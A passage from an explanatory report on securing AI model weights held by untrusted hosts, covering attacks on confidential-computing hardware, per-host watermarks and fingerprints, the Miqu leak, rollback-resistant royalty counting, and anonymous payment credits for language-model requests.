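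In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack on DDR5 servers that uses a board built from 159 dollars' worth of parts. It exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can check that data in memory are properly encrypted but not that they are the latest version. The board blocks some updates to memory, so the processor keeps using the old data. Installing the board takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software. Earlier boards for attacking DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this one runs at full speed.

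The DDRop team read a victim's memory on Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, by switching on the victim's debug mode. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, so at least one of five would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. The team also gave their own virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one, which let it pass attestation. Intel had recommended a stronger memory setting against Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would not prevent this forgery. The effect on AMD was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

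The chip makers do not dispute these results. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 paper in which it had excluded such attacks, and declined to register a vulnerability. It kept that position in its 2025 security notice, *TEE.fail*. AMD said it planned no fix for address tampering (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models. AMD does sometimes fix flaws that require physical access to exploit, when new firmware is enough. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it repaired one such flaw in its security processor in December 2025.

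A better memory design would need new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption in existing processors through an update. Until such chips exist, the makers are in effect advising customers to trust whoever runs the data centre. That is reasonable advice for a bank worried about hackers, but it doesn't help a model owner who worries that the company running the data centre might steal the model.

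### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked page

Processors manage memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier examples fills about 17 million pages. A host that read one page would have 4,096 of the model's 70 billion weights, and would need nearly all the other pages to run the model.

With a stolen attestation key, the host can get the whole model from one exchange with the key broker. It runs its own program on an ordinary computer, writes an attestation containing the approved program's fingerprint and a newly made public key, and signs it with the stolen key. The broker checks the attestation and, because the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches, replies with the master key. The host then decrypts the model file, which it already stores.

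Chuang and colleagues tried this kind of deception on real software. They ran a chat program for language models without any protection, using forged Intel attestations and, for the NVIDIA check, an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. The interposers tap only the server's main memory, but a host with a false attestation doesn't need to read the GPU's memory.

The owner probably would not notice. The broker's log would show one key release for one server start, as it would with an honest host, and the false machine could keep serving customers normally. A single leaked page can do similar damage only if it contains the master key or an attestation key.

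### Attacks that leave the case closed

Some attacks need only control of the host's software, and hardware makers generally fix the flaws that allow them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. The host controls the motherboard's startup firmware, which can skip a step that locks AMD's memory protection. The host could then read protected memory and forge attestations, and the attack worked every time. AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and has since issued firmware updates.

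StackWarp, a hardware flaw that a German research centre disclosed in January 2026, let a host run its own code inside AMD's protected virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), a host could use it to recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD had released its main updates for the flaw in July and October 2025.

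A firmware update cannot secure a chip whose root secret has already been extracted. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack that extracts this secret from AMD's Milan processors, the EPYC 7003 series. These chips derive their attestation keys from the root secret and the firmware version, so anyone who has the secret can also make a valid key for newer firmware. Requiring current firmware therefore no longer protects the owner of the weights from a compromised chip.

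Side channels are harder to close. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that the host still shares the physical hardware with the virtual machines it cannot read. Their tool, TDXRay, traces which memory addresses a protected virtual machine uses. AMD considers such techniques known and outside what it promises to prevent, according to AMD's *TDXRay*. The risk to weights is limited because the trace shows addresses, not contents. As *CloakLM* points out, model-serving software reads the weights in a predictable order, so the trace should reveal more about the model's architecture than about its weights. Software that handles keys or users' text is more exposed to this kind of attack.

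The approved program can also have bugs. It communicates with the outside world through the host, which can pose as a storage service or an internet name server and send it malformed replies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that one error in reading such a reply could let the host run code inside the protected area. They also mention insecure backups, which can expose the weights without any attack on the protected hardware.

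### Which defence answers which failure

| Failure | Defence | What the defence misses |
|---|---|---|
| A false machine with a stolen attestation key | The key broker answers only listed chips | A key taken from a listed chip |
| A board inside a listed server | Inspections by the owner, seals on the case, guarded rooms | Tampering between visits that leaves the seals intact |
| Firmware with a known flaw | A minimum version in the release policy | Unreported flaws and chips that have lost their root secret |
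| A bug in the protected program | A small, audited program and a ban on retired versions | Bugs that the auditors overlook |
| Weights leaving through the program's own connection | A limit on outgoing data | A host that decrypts the stored file with a stolen key |
| A leaked master key | A separate key for each host and regular rotation | Files that the thief has already decrypted |
| A readable backup | Encryption or deletion of every spare copy | Copies made before the clean-up |

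The list of chips works because each processor has a unique number, which appears in its attestation or in the maker's certificate. In Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation signs a list of the numbers of the machines it controls. The broker performs the usual attestation check and then looks for the number in the signed list, which adds about 5 milliseconds. A stolen key doesn't let another machine pass this check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The organisation can also remove a chip from its list without waiting for the maker to act.

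Intel lets the owner of a machine sign for it, but only on Intel processors. AMD gives each registered cloud company its own attestation key, so a verifier can tell which company a machine belongs to.

A list also helps against diversion, in which someone silently redirects a connection meant for one server to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and that none prevented diversion.

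The value of the list depends on who signs it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links an attestation to a second security chip that the cloud provider vouches for. It treats the data centre as a neutral party, on the reasoning that the damage to its reputation from tampering with its own servers would outweigh any gain. This suits an owner who rents from a large cloud company and fears everybody else, but if the owner suspects the host, the host is only vouching for itself. Sakurai likewise excludes attackers who can reach the listed machines.

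An owner worried about the host would itself have to inspect each server, record its chip number and seal the case. If staff can fit a board in minutes, they could do so between annual inspections, so the visits would need to be frequent or the seals very good. Owners might reasonably do this for a few dozen servers in one building, but it seems impractical for a model spread over thousands of machines in many countries. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected.

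Limits on outgoing data help mainly against an outsider who has broken into an honest host. But an attacker who could run code inside the approved program might remove the limit, and a host with the master key does not need to send anything out of the protected area.

If each host has its own key and the owner rotates (replaces) it every month, a thief who steals this month's key cannot open next month's file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn of thieves who copy encrypted weights now and wait for a chance to decrypt them. New keys don't protect a file that has already been copied, so the owner should also destroy old keys. As with the content keys in the licence schemes, none of this protects a copy that the host has already decrypted.

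### A different mark in each host's copy

Once a readable copy exists, the owner can try to trace it to a host by its watermark, which is different in each host's version. In a simple scheme, the owner picks, say, a million weights and a secret list of plus and minus signs for each host, then raises or lowers each chosen weight by 0.001 to match that host's list. These changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers.

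To check a suspicious file, the owner subtracts the original weights from those in the file, multiplies each difference by the sign on a host's list, and takes the average:

score = average of sᵢ × (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the sign for weight i, +1 or −1, wᵢ is the original weight and wᵢ′ is the weight in the suspicious file. For the host that received this copy, every product is 0.001, so the score is 0.001. For any other host, about half the signs are wrong and the score is close to zero.

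The mark can survive a lot of accidental damage. If someone trains the stolen model further, each weight might drift by about 0.01 in a random direction, ten times the size of the mark. Over a million weights, the drift mostly cancels out, leaving an error of about 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.00001 in the score, and the mark is 100 times larger than that. Merging the copy half and half with an unmarked model, a common way to combine the skills of two models, would reduce the score to about 0.0005, which still stands out clearly. Rounding the weights to save memory has much the same effect as random drift.

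A thief who knows about the marks can hide their positions by reordering the rows of the tables, but the owner can use the original to match the rows again, much as the ArrowMatch attack did. Two hosts that compare their copies can find and blur every mark where their signs differ, but they cannot see the marks where their signs agree, which still point to both of them.

This check requires the leaked file. If a thief offers the model only as an online service, the owner can look for a fingerprint in its answers instead. Before delivery, the owner trains each host's copy to give particular odd replies to a few secret prompts. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each reply, its chance of matching all of five replies would be 1 in 10¹⁵.

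In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 such fingerprints into a Google model with about 2 billion weights without making it worse. That would allow more than 1,200 for each of 20 hosts. The fingerprints persisted after ordinary further training. Merging the model with another can weaken them, so *MergePrint* (Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) trains the fingerprints against a simulated merged model.

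These tests mostly concern people who reuse a model without trying to remove anything. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a dishonest host, and presents attacks that defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. Such a host controls all of the stolen model's inputs and outputs, so it can try to recognise the secret prompts or suppress the odd replies they trigger.

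Fingerprints are therefore good evidence against a careless thief but weak evidence against a determined one. They are no help against a thief who uses the model privately, since the owner has neither a file to examine nor a service to query. A match identifies the copy but not the person who took it, who could be the host's manager, one of its technicians or an outsider who broke in. The owner should delete its own readable version of each marked copy, or the host can argue that the leak came from the owner.

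### The Miqu leak and the law

In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked the "miqu-1-70b" files. They came from a model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, according to Arthur Mensch. If the customer had received only encrypted weights for a sealed server, the employee would have had to attack the machine instead of copying files.

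Outsiders suspected the leaked model was Mistral's before the company confirmed it, partly because the files called for the same prompt format as Mistral's own models and the answers were similar. Within days, Mensch acknowledged the leak and mentioned that the copy carried a watermark. He didn't explain publicly how the mark worked, whether it differed between customers or whether Mistral had needed it to find the source. The case shows that at least one developer marked its weights, but not that marks can trace a leak.

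Mensch did not name the customer or the employee. On Hugging Face, he suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and he did not publicly demand that the files be removed. Other users converted the compressed files into a format suitable for further training and merged them with other models. By then, Mistral could not have recalled the weights, even by having the original upload removed.

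After a leak like this, the owner can sue the customer for breach of contract, but the contract binds only those who signed it and may cap the damages. Two trade-secret laws from 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the European Union's directive on trade secrets, also cover people who received the secret from someone else and knew, or should have known, that it was stolen. They protect information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Courts can order someone to stop using the secret and to pay damages, and the US law allows an additional award of up to twice the damages for wilful theft. Encryption, access logs and a separate mark for each host help the owner to prove reasonable steps and to show which customer's copy leaked. Mistral might have had difficulty proving reasonable steps, because Mensch described the model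 as one that the company had distributed "quite openly". Once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, the secret is effectively gone, and the owner may be able to get only damages from the original leaker. If the copy is still with a single host, a court can order the host to delete it, but the owner has no reliable way to check that no other copy remains.

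## Counting paid use without knowing the user

Sealing the weights doesn't determine how much the host and its users owe. If users pay the host 20 cents per request and the host owes the model owner 5 of those cents as a royalty, a host that reports only 600 of its 1,000 requests saves 20 dollars. Users also have a reason to make more requests than their balance covers.

The system therefore needs one count of what each user spends and another, for royalties, of how much the model runs. Only the first affects users' anonymity, which anonymous credits can protect. The royalty count needs no information about users, but it has to be made on a machine owned by the company that gains from falsifying it.

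### A royalty counter on the host's machine

Some AI software already counts its own use on customers' machines. Microsoft offers a version of its AI services that runs offline. A licence file decrypts parts of the software, which then writes usage records to a storage volume. Customers control that storage, so they could at least delete the records or restore an older copy. Customers whose machines are online must let the software send billing data to Microsoft.

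*OML* (2024) proposes that a host ask the owner's platform for a signed permission before every query, and that the platform use these permissions to bill the host. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes the same arrangement. To catch hosts that skip the request, the owner builds fingerprints into the model, which are secret prompts that trigger secret replies, and testers posing as ordinary users send those prompts. If the model gives the secret reply and the host has no permission for that query, the host has broken the agreement. A host that skipped 40 per cent of permissions at random would have a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of escaping ten such tests. But a host that can defeat the fingerprints would escape them all.

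Protected hardware makes the counter itself harder to cheat, because the program that holds the weights can also do the counting:

1. When the program starts, it generates a signing key inside the protected area. The owner's key broker notes the matching public key before it releases the master key for the weights.
2. For each request, the program adds the tokens used to a running total.
3. Every few minutes, the program signs the total together with a sequence number and sends both to the owner.
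4. The owner checks the signature, makes sure that neither number has fallen, and bills the host.
5. If the owner hasn't confirmed a total for some time, the program stops.

The host can't edit the total or swap the program for another, so any cheating has to happen around the program.

### Turning the counter back

A protected area covers memory but not disks. The program can encrypt what it writes to disk and add a checksum that reveals changes, but an old copy of the file still decrypts and matches its checksum. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can get around the limit by repeatedly crashing the machine, restoring the old disk and restarting the program. Security researchers call this a rollback attack.

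A host can do the same to a royalty counter. It copies the disk when the total stands at 600 requests, serves 400 more, cuts the power and puts the old copy back. The restarted program finds a valid record of 600 requests and continues from there. Losing power wiped its memory, so it can't distinguish this from an ordinary power failure. The owner will notice only if it has already received a higher total.

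The program must also save the new total before it releases the answer. Otherwise, the host can cut the power between the two steps and get an uncounted answer without tampering with the disk.

A host could also start two copies of the program from the same saved total, serve 500 requests with each, and forward the reports from only one. The owner can prevent this by having the key broker issue a separate release for every start and expecting reports from each copy. *SecureLease* (2022) notes more generally that protected hardware stops an attacker from modifying a program but not from running it as often as they like.

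One remedy is a monotonic counter, which hardware can raise but never lower. Intel offered such counters for SGX on some processors, but *CRISP* (2024) describes them as impractical because they are slow and have usage limits. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds for each increase. A user who waits several seconds for an answer would hardly notice the delay, but a server that raised the counter for each request could handle at most about 16 requests per second. The program could instead raise the counter once before serving each batch of 1,000 requests. After a crash, the host would owe royalties on the whole batch.

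Chu and colleagues copy disk writes to other machines and restore the latest version from there after a crash. This reduced speed by at most 19 per cent in most of their tests, but throughput fell by 71 per cent in a mail-server test that constantly forced data onto the disk. A royalty counter also has to force every update onto the disk, though it writes only a few bytes per answer. If all the backup machines are in the host's building, the host can switch them off together, so the owner would want to keep one elsewhere.

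The simplest method may be to keep the host's remaining allowance only in memory. The owner sells the host an allowance of, say, 100 requests for 5 dollars and sends it to one running copy of the program. Cutting the power destroys the unused part, so a host that tries to turn back the counter loses money. An honest host loses at most 5 dollars per crash. A server that handles one request per second would need a new allowance every 100 seconds, which is much easier than asking the owner about each request. According to *SecureLease*, a remote check before every run takes more than a second.

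The royalty count is reliable only while the weights stay secret, because none of these measures counts a request that never reaches the sealed program. A host that has extracted the weights with a stolen attestation key can serve most of its customers from an ordinary computer, while the genuine machine reports accurate totals for the rest.

### What the signed total should contain

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates five kinds of tokens in a bill: prompt tokens the model processes, prompt tokens reused from a cache, tokens added to the cache, hidden reasoning tokens and answer tokens. Each can have its own price. In the paper's system, TokenProv, the parties fix the version of the price list before a call begins, so nobody can switch to a more favourable one afterwards.

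TokenProv addresses cheating by a broker, a company that passes users' calls on to model providers. Suppose a user makes two calls costing 10 and 30 cents. The broker submits the 30-cent receipt twice and leaves out the 10-cent one. Both entries carry a genuine signature and add up to the total on the bill, but the user pays 60 cents instead of 40. To prevent this, the broker and the provider both sign a record each time the broker hands over a call. An auditor then requires exactly one receipt for every call the provider accepted. Either company can send its records directly to the auditor, which exposes calls that the other left out.

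With ordinary signed receipts, TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and throughput was between 94 and 107 per cent of normal across five models. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraud attempts in the tests. TokenProv can also use protected hardware to show that a receipt matches what the model did, but this again requires a defence against rollback.

A model owner could adopt the same rule for royalties, but an auditor can only compare records that somebody submits, so the host and a user could hide a call by agreeing not to report it. TokenProv also has users sign an authorisation for each task, so a user who always signed with the same key would be easy to recognise.

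### Credits that the seller signs without seeing them

Users can pay for credits under their own names and still spend them anonymously if the host can't match the credits it sold to the credits it receives. David Chaum proposed blind signatures for this purpose in 1982. The host signs a disguised credit, and the signature stays valid after the buyer removes the disguise.

The version that uses RSA, a widely used kind of public-key cryptography, works with remainders after division by a large number N. The host publishes N and a number e, and keeps another number d secret. The numbers are chosen so that raising to the power d and then to the power e returns the original value. With the toy values N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, buying and spending a credit works like this:

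1. The user picks a random serial number, 5, and a random disguise, 2. The user sends the host 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33.
2. The host takes the payment and signs the 7 by raising it to its secret power: 7⁷ leaves 28.
3. The user divides 28 by the disguise, 2, and gets 14. This is the host's signature on 5, because 5⁷ leaves 14.
4. Later, the user sends 5 and 14 with a request. The host checks that 14³ leaves 5 and that nobody has spent serial number 5 before.

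At the sale, the host sees 7 and 28. When the user spends the credit, the host sees 5 and 14. It can't connect the two pairs, because the 7 could also have hidden serial number 13 with a disguise of 4. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. They also hash the serial number first, which prevents users from combining old signatures into new credits.

The serial number is an early form of the nullifier used in newer schemes, a one-time value that reveals when somebody spends a credit twice but not who spent it.

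Because the host can't see what it is signing, every credit signed with the same key has to be worth the same amount. *A Privacy-Preserving Electronic Payment System for DRM* (Soodkhah Mohammadi and Ghaemi Bafghi, 2013) addresses a related problem with films and books, where the price can reveal which title an anonymous customer is buying. In its system, customers pay one unit at a time, the seller can't link the payments, and each payment unlocks part of the decryption key.

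With one-cent credits, a 20-cent request to a language model would take 20 signatures, and a 100-dollar balance would be 10,000 credits. The user would also have to decide how many credits to send before anyone knew how long the answer would be.

### Exposing a buyer who exceeds the limit

Joshi and Petrlic wanted a way to sell licences for at most n runs without learning who was using them. They hid the buyer with ring signatures, which let a person sign on behalf of a group without its help. The signer combines their own private key with the public keys of, say, 999 other people. Anyone can then check that one of the 1,000 signed, but not which one. An anonymous recipient scheme hides who receives a message. This protects users from companies that are "honest but curious", meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it.

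Anonymity makes a limit on runs harder to enforce, because the software provider can't look up how many a customer has left. Joshi and Petrlic used secret sharing so that users stay anonymous unless they exceed n runs, which gives the provider enough information to identify them.

The standard form of secret sharing shows how such a trap can work. For a limit of two runs, the user's identity, 42, becomes the starting value of a curve:

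y = 42 + 7x + 3x²

The user keeps the curve secret and reveals one point on it with each run. All results are remainders after division by 101. The first two runs reveal the points (1, 52) and (2, 68), and for every possible identity there is a curve of this kind through both. A third run reveals (3, 90), which leaves only one curve, and the provider can calculate where it starts:

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

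A limit of n runs needs a curve with n secret coefficients besides the identity, and n + 1 points to reveal it.

The smartcard in Petrlic and Sekula's protocol blocks a run beyond the limit, whereas this method identifies the user afterwards. That deters a customer with something to lose, but not someone who registered with a stolen identity. The simple version above also doesn't specify how the provider would know which points belong to the same buyer. Sorting them by buyer would let the provider link the runs, but without sorting it would have to try huge numbers of combinations to find a cheat. Newer schemes avoid this by attaching a nullifier to every credit, so the provider can spot a reused credit immediately.

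### Anonymous Credit Tokens

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes credits that a user can spend in part. Schlesinger and Katz, both at Google, published the design as an Internet-Draft, a working document that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) may develop into an internet standard. The host issues one token that holds the user's balance. For each payment, the user gives up the old token and receives a new one holding the remaining balance.

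The design relies on points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points or multiply them by a number, but it is practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. Everyone knows the points G, H1, H2, H3 and H4. To buy c credits, the user picks a random nullifier k and a random number r, and sends the host

K = k·H2 + r·H3

The r hides the k. The host has a secret key, sk. It adds the credits, picks a random number e and signs:

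A = (G + c·H1 + ctx·H4 + K) / (e + sk)

The value ctx is a label that identifies, for example, the service or the month. The user now has a signed token for c credits, and the host knows c but not k.

Suppose the token holds 10,000 cents. A request will cost at most 50 cents, but nobody knows the exact price until the model has finished. A payment then works like this:

1. The user reveals the nullifier k and the amount, 50. The user doesn't show the signature itself, only a randomly altered version of it.
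2. The user adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the host that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It shows that the host signed a token with this nullifier and that the balance left after the payment is not negative.
3. The user also sends a sealed value containing the remaining 9,950 cents and a new nullifier. The host can't read it, but the proof shows that the amount inside is right.
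4. The host checks that nobody has used k before and adds it to its list.
5. The model answers, and the actual price turns out to be 20 cents. The host adds 30·H1 to the sealed value, which raises the hidden balance by 30 cents, and signs the result.
6. The user has a new token for 9,980 cents, with a nullifier that the host has never seen.

To prove that the remaining balance isn't negative, the user writes it as a fixed number of binary digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. Fourteen digits can represent any amount up to 16,383, which is enough for this balance. If a user with 30 cents tried to spend 50, the remaining balance of −20 would become a huge number in this kind of arithmetic, and 14 digits couldn't represent it.

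A token is 192 bytes. With 14 binary digits, the proof for each payment is 2,240 bytes. The host stores 32 bytes for every nullifier, so a billion payments would fill 32 gigabytes. It can delete old nullifiers if tokens expire.

Schlesinger and Katz require the host's software to check and record a nullifier in a single step, because otherwise a user could send two copies of a token at once and have both accepted. The software must also keep a copy of the change for a while. If the connection fails after the host records the nullifier but before the new token arrives, the user loses the old token without getting a replacement. It must also give many users the same label, because a host that gave each buyer a different one could link all of that buyer's payments.

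A token can pay for only one request at a time, because the user needs the change from one payment before making the next. A program that sends ten requests at once would need ten tokens.

The anonymity doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. Someone with a future quantum computer could forge credits, which would hurt the host, but couldn't work out who had spent earlier credits.

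### Paying from a deposit

In *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026), Crapis and Buterin proposed a scheme that allows several requests at once. The user pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program that can hold money on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, and sends a proof with each request that the deposit still covers it.

The user picks a secret number k and registers its hash with the deposit D. Every request has a ticket number i, which starts at 0, and a maximum price C. After each request, the server gives the user a signed refund for the difference between C and the actual price. The user adds up the refunds so far to get R, and proves that

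(i + 1)·C ≤ D + R

The left side is the most that the user's requests so far, including the new one, could have cost. The proof also shows that the user's registration is on the contract's list and that the server signed the refunds. It does not reveal the registration, i or R.

For example, a user deposits 100 dollars. The maximum price is 50 cents, the actual price is always 20 cents, and the user waits for each refund before sending the next request. Before request number i, the user has received i refunds of 30 cents, so the condition is

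0.50 × (i + 1) ≤ 100 + 0.30 × i

This simplifies to 0.20 × i ≤ 99.50, so i can be at most 497. Counting from 0, that makes 498 requests. They cost 99.60 dollars and leave 40 cents, less than the 50 cents another request has to reserve.

Without refunds, the deposit would cover only 200 requests. A user who doesn't want to wait can send 200 at once and another 120 after receiving the 60 dollars in refunds. In the discussion below the proposal, one participant defended refunds by citing their own use of commercial models, where a request might require a budget of more than 5 dollars but cost about a cent on average.

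Every refund ticket also needs a unique number, or a user could count the same refund twice. Crapis and Buterin mention such a number only as a possibility.

### How spending twice reveals the secret

To stop users from reusing a ticket number, Crapis and Buterin adopt an existing technique called a rate-limit nullifier. The user's software computes a second secret, a, from k and the ticket number. It turns the message into a number x with a hash function, and sends x together with

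y = k + a·x

The nullifier is the hash of a, so two requests with the same ticket number have the same nullifier.

In a small example with remainders after division by 101, let k = 42 and a = 7. The first message gives x = 3, so y = 42 + 7 × 3 = 63. The server has the point (3, 63) on a line but not the line's slope. Each possible slope a gives a different k (63 if a = 0, 60 if a = 1), so every value of k is still possible.

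If the user sends a second message with the same ticket, and this one gives x = 10, then y = 42 + 70 = 112, which leaves 11. The server now has two points on the same line and can calculate its slope:

a = (11 − 63) / (10 − 3) = −52 / 7

In this arithmetic, −52 equals 49, so the server finds a = 49 / 7 = 7 and then k = 63 − 7 × 3 = 42. Anyone who knows k can claim the user's deposit.

The user's past requests also lose their anonymity. The server can use k to compute a, and then the nullifier, for tickets 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find all the user's earlier requests in its records. This could happen to an honest user whose phone restores an old backup and reuses ticket numbers. Resending exactly the same message is harmless because it gives the same point.

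If a single server handles all requests, it can reject a repeated nullifier, as in Anonymous Credit Tokens. The penalty matters when several servers accept requests and compare their lists later.

Using the deposit both as a penalty and as payment creates another problem, which two participants raised in the discussion recorded in *ZK API Usage Credits*. One imagined a server that collects its money after every ten requests. A user could make nine requests, deliberately use a ticket twice and try to claim their own deposit before the server does. If this worked, the user would get nine answers for free. The other participant suggested holding back claimed deposits for a while so that the server could dispute the claims.

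### The balance that linked a user's requests

In the first version, the user's proof covers every refund the user has received. By the 498th request in the example, the proof has to check 497 signatures. Crapis and Buterin therefore added a second version, in which the server keeps a sealed running total of the refunds. The total R is inside a commitment such as

E = g^R · h^b

where g and h are public numbers and b is a random number that hides R. To add a refund of 30 cents, the server multiplies E by g³⁰, which raises the hidden total by 30. It signs the new commitment and returns it to the user, without ever learning R.

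A participant in the discussion noticed that users had to send the current commitment to the server with each request. The server had signed that same value after the user's previous request, so it could link each request to the one before, even though the nullifiers were unlinkable. The participant published a short simulation that recovered every user's complete chain of requests from the server's records.

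To repair this, the user multiplies the commitment by h raised to a new random power before sending it. The total inside stays the same, but the commitment looks completely different. The user must also prove that the altered commitment contains the same total as the one the server signed. The participant pointed out that the server's signature must stay valid after the change, which requires a special kind of signature. Crapis replied that he had added the random change to the specification. He also removed from the second version the option of sending several requests at once, because the user needs each updated total before the next request.

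Anonymous Credit Tokens don't have this flaw, because the user alters the signature at random before every payment and never shows the same sealed balance twice.

### Combining the two counts

If the host sells the credits, the owner can't rely on the host's list of used nullifiers to check the royalties, because the host could leave some out. In the standard version of Anonymous Credit Tokens, the owner also couldn't verify the entries on the list, because verification requires the issuer's secret key. Schlesinger and Katz have drafted a variant that lets anyone verify payments, which would catch invented payments but not missing ones.

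The owner can instead sell the credits itself, as in the Paderborn protocol, and pay the host for each one the host hands in. That protocol could not stop a host from serving customers without a licence, but the sealed program can refuse any request without a valid credit.

With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the owner would have to be online for every request, because signing the user's remaining credits takes the issuer's secret key. Putting that key into the sealed program would avoid the delay of contacting the owner, but someone who extracted it could create unlimited credits. Either way, the owner should keep the list of nullifiers on its own machines, because if the list were on the host's disk, the host could restore an old copy and let a friend spend the same credit again.

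The sealed program can also protect users from overcharging. In the scheme by Crapis and Buterin, the server reports the actual price, and anonymous users can't easily dispute it without giving up their anonymity. If the sealed program calculates the refund, the host can't inflate the price.

Protected hardware could also hide which user sent each request. In *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026), the service checks a user's identity once, and its protected hardware issues a credential. For each request, the user encrypts the credential and a counter so that only the protected area can read them. The protected area checks that the user is still within the limit and gives the service a one-time value. The service can't tell whose value it is, but a repeated value shows that someone has reused a count.

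The check took about 70 microseconds, which allows 13,900 requests per second on one processor core, and was about 28 times faster than two schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs. But the anonymity depends on hardware in the host's possession, and Akama and colleagues exclude physical attacks. A host that broke the hardware could obtain both the weights and the users' identities. An owner could use protected hardware for the royalties and cryptographic credits for anonymity, so that breaking the hardware wouldn't reveal who had bought which credit.

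### Anonymous tokens in use

Systems in use today mostly rely on simple tokens of fixed value. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone and attaches a single-use credential to each one. Apple makes the credentials with RSA blind signatures, so its servers can check that a request comes from an authorised user without learning which user. Apple offered the service without a charge per request, so each token only has to represent one request and the system doesn't have to give change.

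Privacy Pass, which the IETF published as a standard in 2024, also issues single-use tokens. Cloudflare has used an early version since 2017 so that visitors don't have to prove repeatedly that they are human. Kagi, a subscription search engine, introduced Privacy Pass in 2025 so that customers can search without their searches being linked to their accounts. Kagi's use is closer to selling anonymous access to a language model, but searches all cost roughly the same, whereas one AI request can cost hundreds of times as much as another.

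Tokens with change are at an earlier stage. Google's implementation of Anonymous Credit Tokens covers the whole protocol, but Schlesinger and Katz describe it as a beta version. The February 2026 draft was due to expire in August, and the IETF's records listed it as an individual submission that no working group had adopted. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) specifies how to use the tokens with Privacy Pass. Meunier works at Cloudflare, so at least two large companies have staff working on the design.

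Developers at Zeko, a blockchain project, built a demonstration of Crapis and Buterin's scheme without the rate limit or the penalty for double spending. They said both were possible but would make the proofs slower. Another developer, whose service passes AI requests to 13 providers, said in the discussion that a much simpler system had taken 290 lines of code. A customer pays once and signs each request with the same key, so the service recognises them every time. The developer considered this acceptable because customers wanted their sessions to continue from one request to the next.

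## What still identifies the user

Even if the credits work perfectly, so that nobody can use a payment to link a request to its buyer or to another request, the host still receives the prompt, writes the answer and knows when it did so. The user's internet provider knows who was online at the time.

Anonymous credits can't stop the host from linking messages within a conversation, because a chat program normally resends the whole conversation with each new message and the host can read it. The credits can only hide links between separate conversations. In the forum discussion of the scheme by Crapis and Buterin, one participant imagined somebody who asks about a local restaurant and then, in a new conversation, about overthrowing the Iranian government. If the provider can't link the two conversations, it can't tell that the same person asked both questions.

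### Prices and lengths

In a scheme with refunds, the server sees the exact price of every request. One price reveals little, but a user's habits can produce a recognisable pattern of prices. If a programmer's software attaches the same 38,000 tokens of instructions to every new conversation, the first request in each one will cost about the same.

Another participant, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, argued that a server could use such features to sort anonymous requests by user. The participant's examples included the length of the answer, the delay before the first token and the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, where a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them.

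For the acceptance rate, the participant cited *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025), by Sandler, Üstün and colleagues. They gave a model school mathematics problems in several languages and found a 13 per cent gap in acceptance between the fastest and slowest languages. They were studying fairness and didn't try to identify anyone. The rate could hint at a prompt's language to someone who can't read the prompt, but a host that can read it learns nothing new. The participant offered no test of the sorting itself.

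The participant proposed flat prices instead of refunds. Users would choose a limit of 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens for the answer and a similar size class for the prompt, then pay a fixed price for the combination. Everyone who chose the same combination would pay the same amount, and the server couldn't cheat by understating a refund.

The participant estimated, without showing a calculation, that unused tokens would add 20 to 40 per cent to the cost. The estimate is plausible if users always pick the smallest class that fits the answer. If answers are spread evenly between 256 and 512 tokens, the average is 384, so paying for 512 costs 33 per cent more. But users must choose before they see the answer. A user who picks 1,024 to be safe pays for 2.7 times as many tokens as the average answer needs, and one who picks 256 gets an answer that is cut off.

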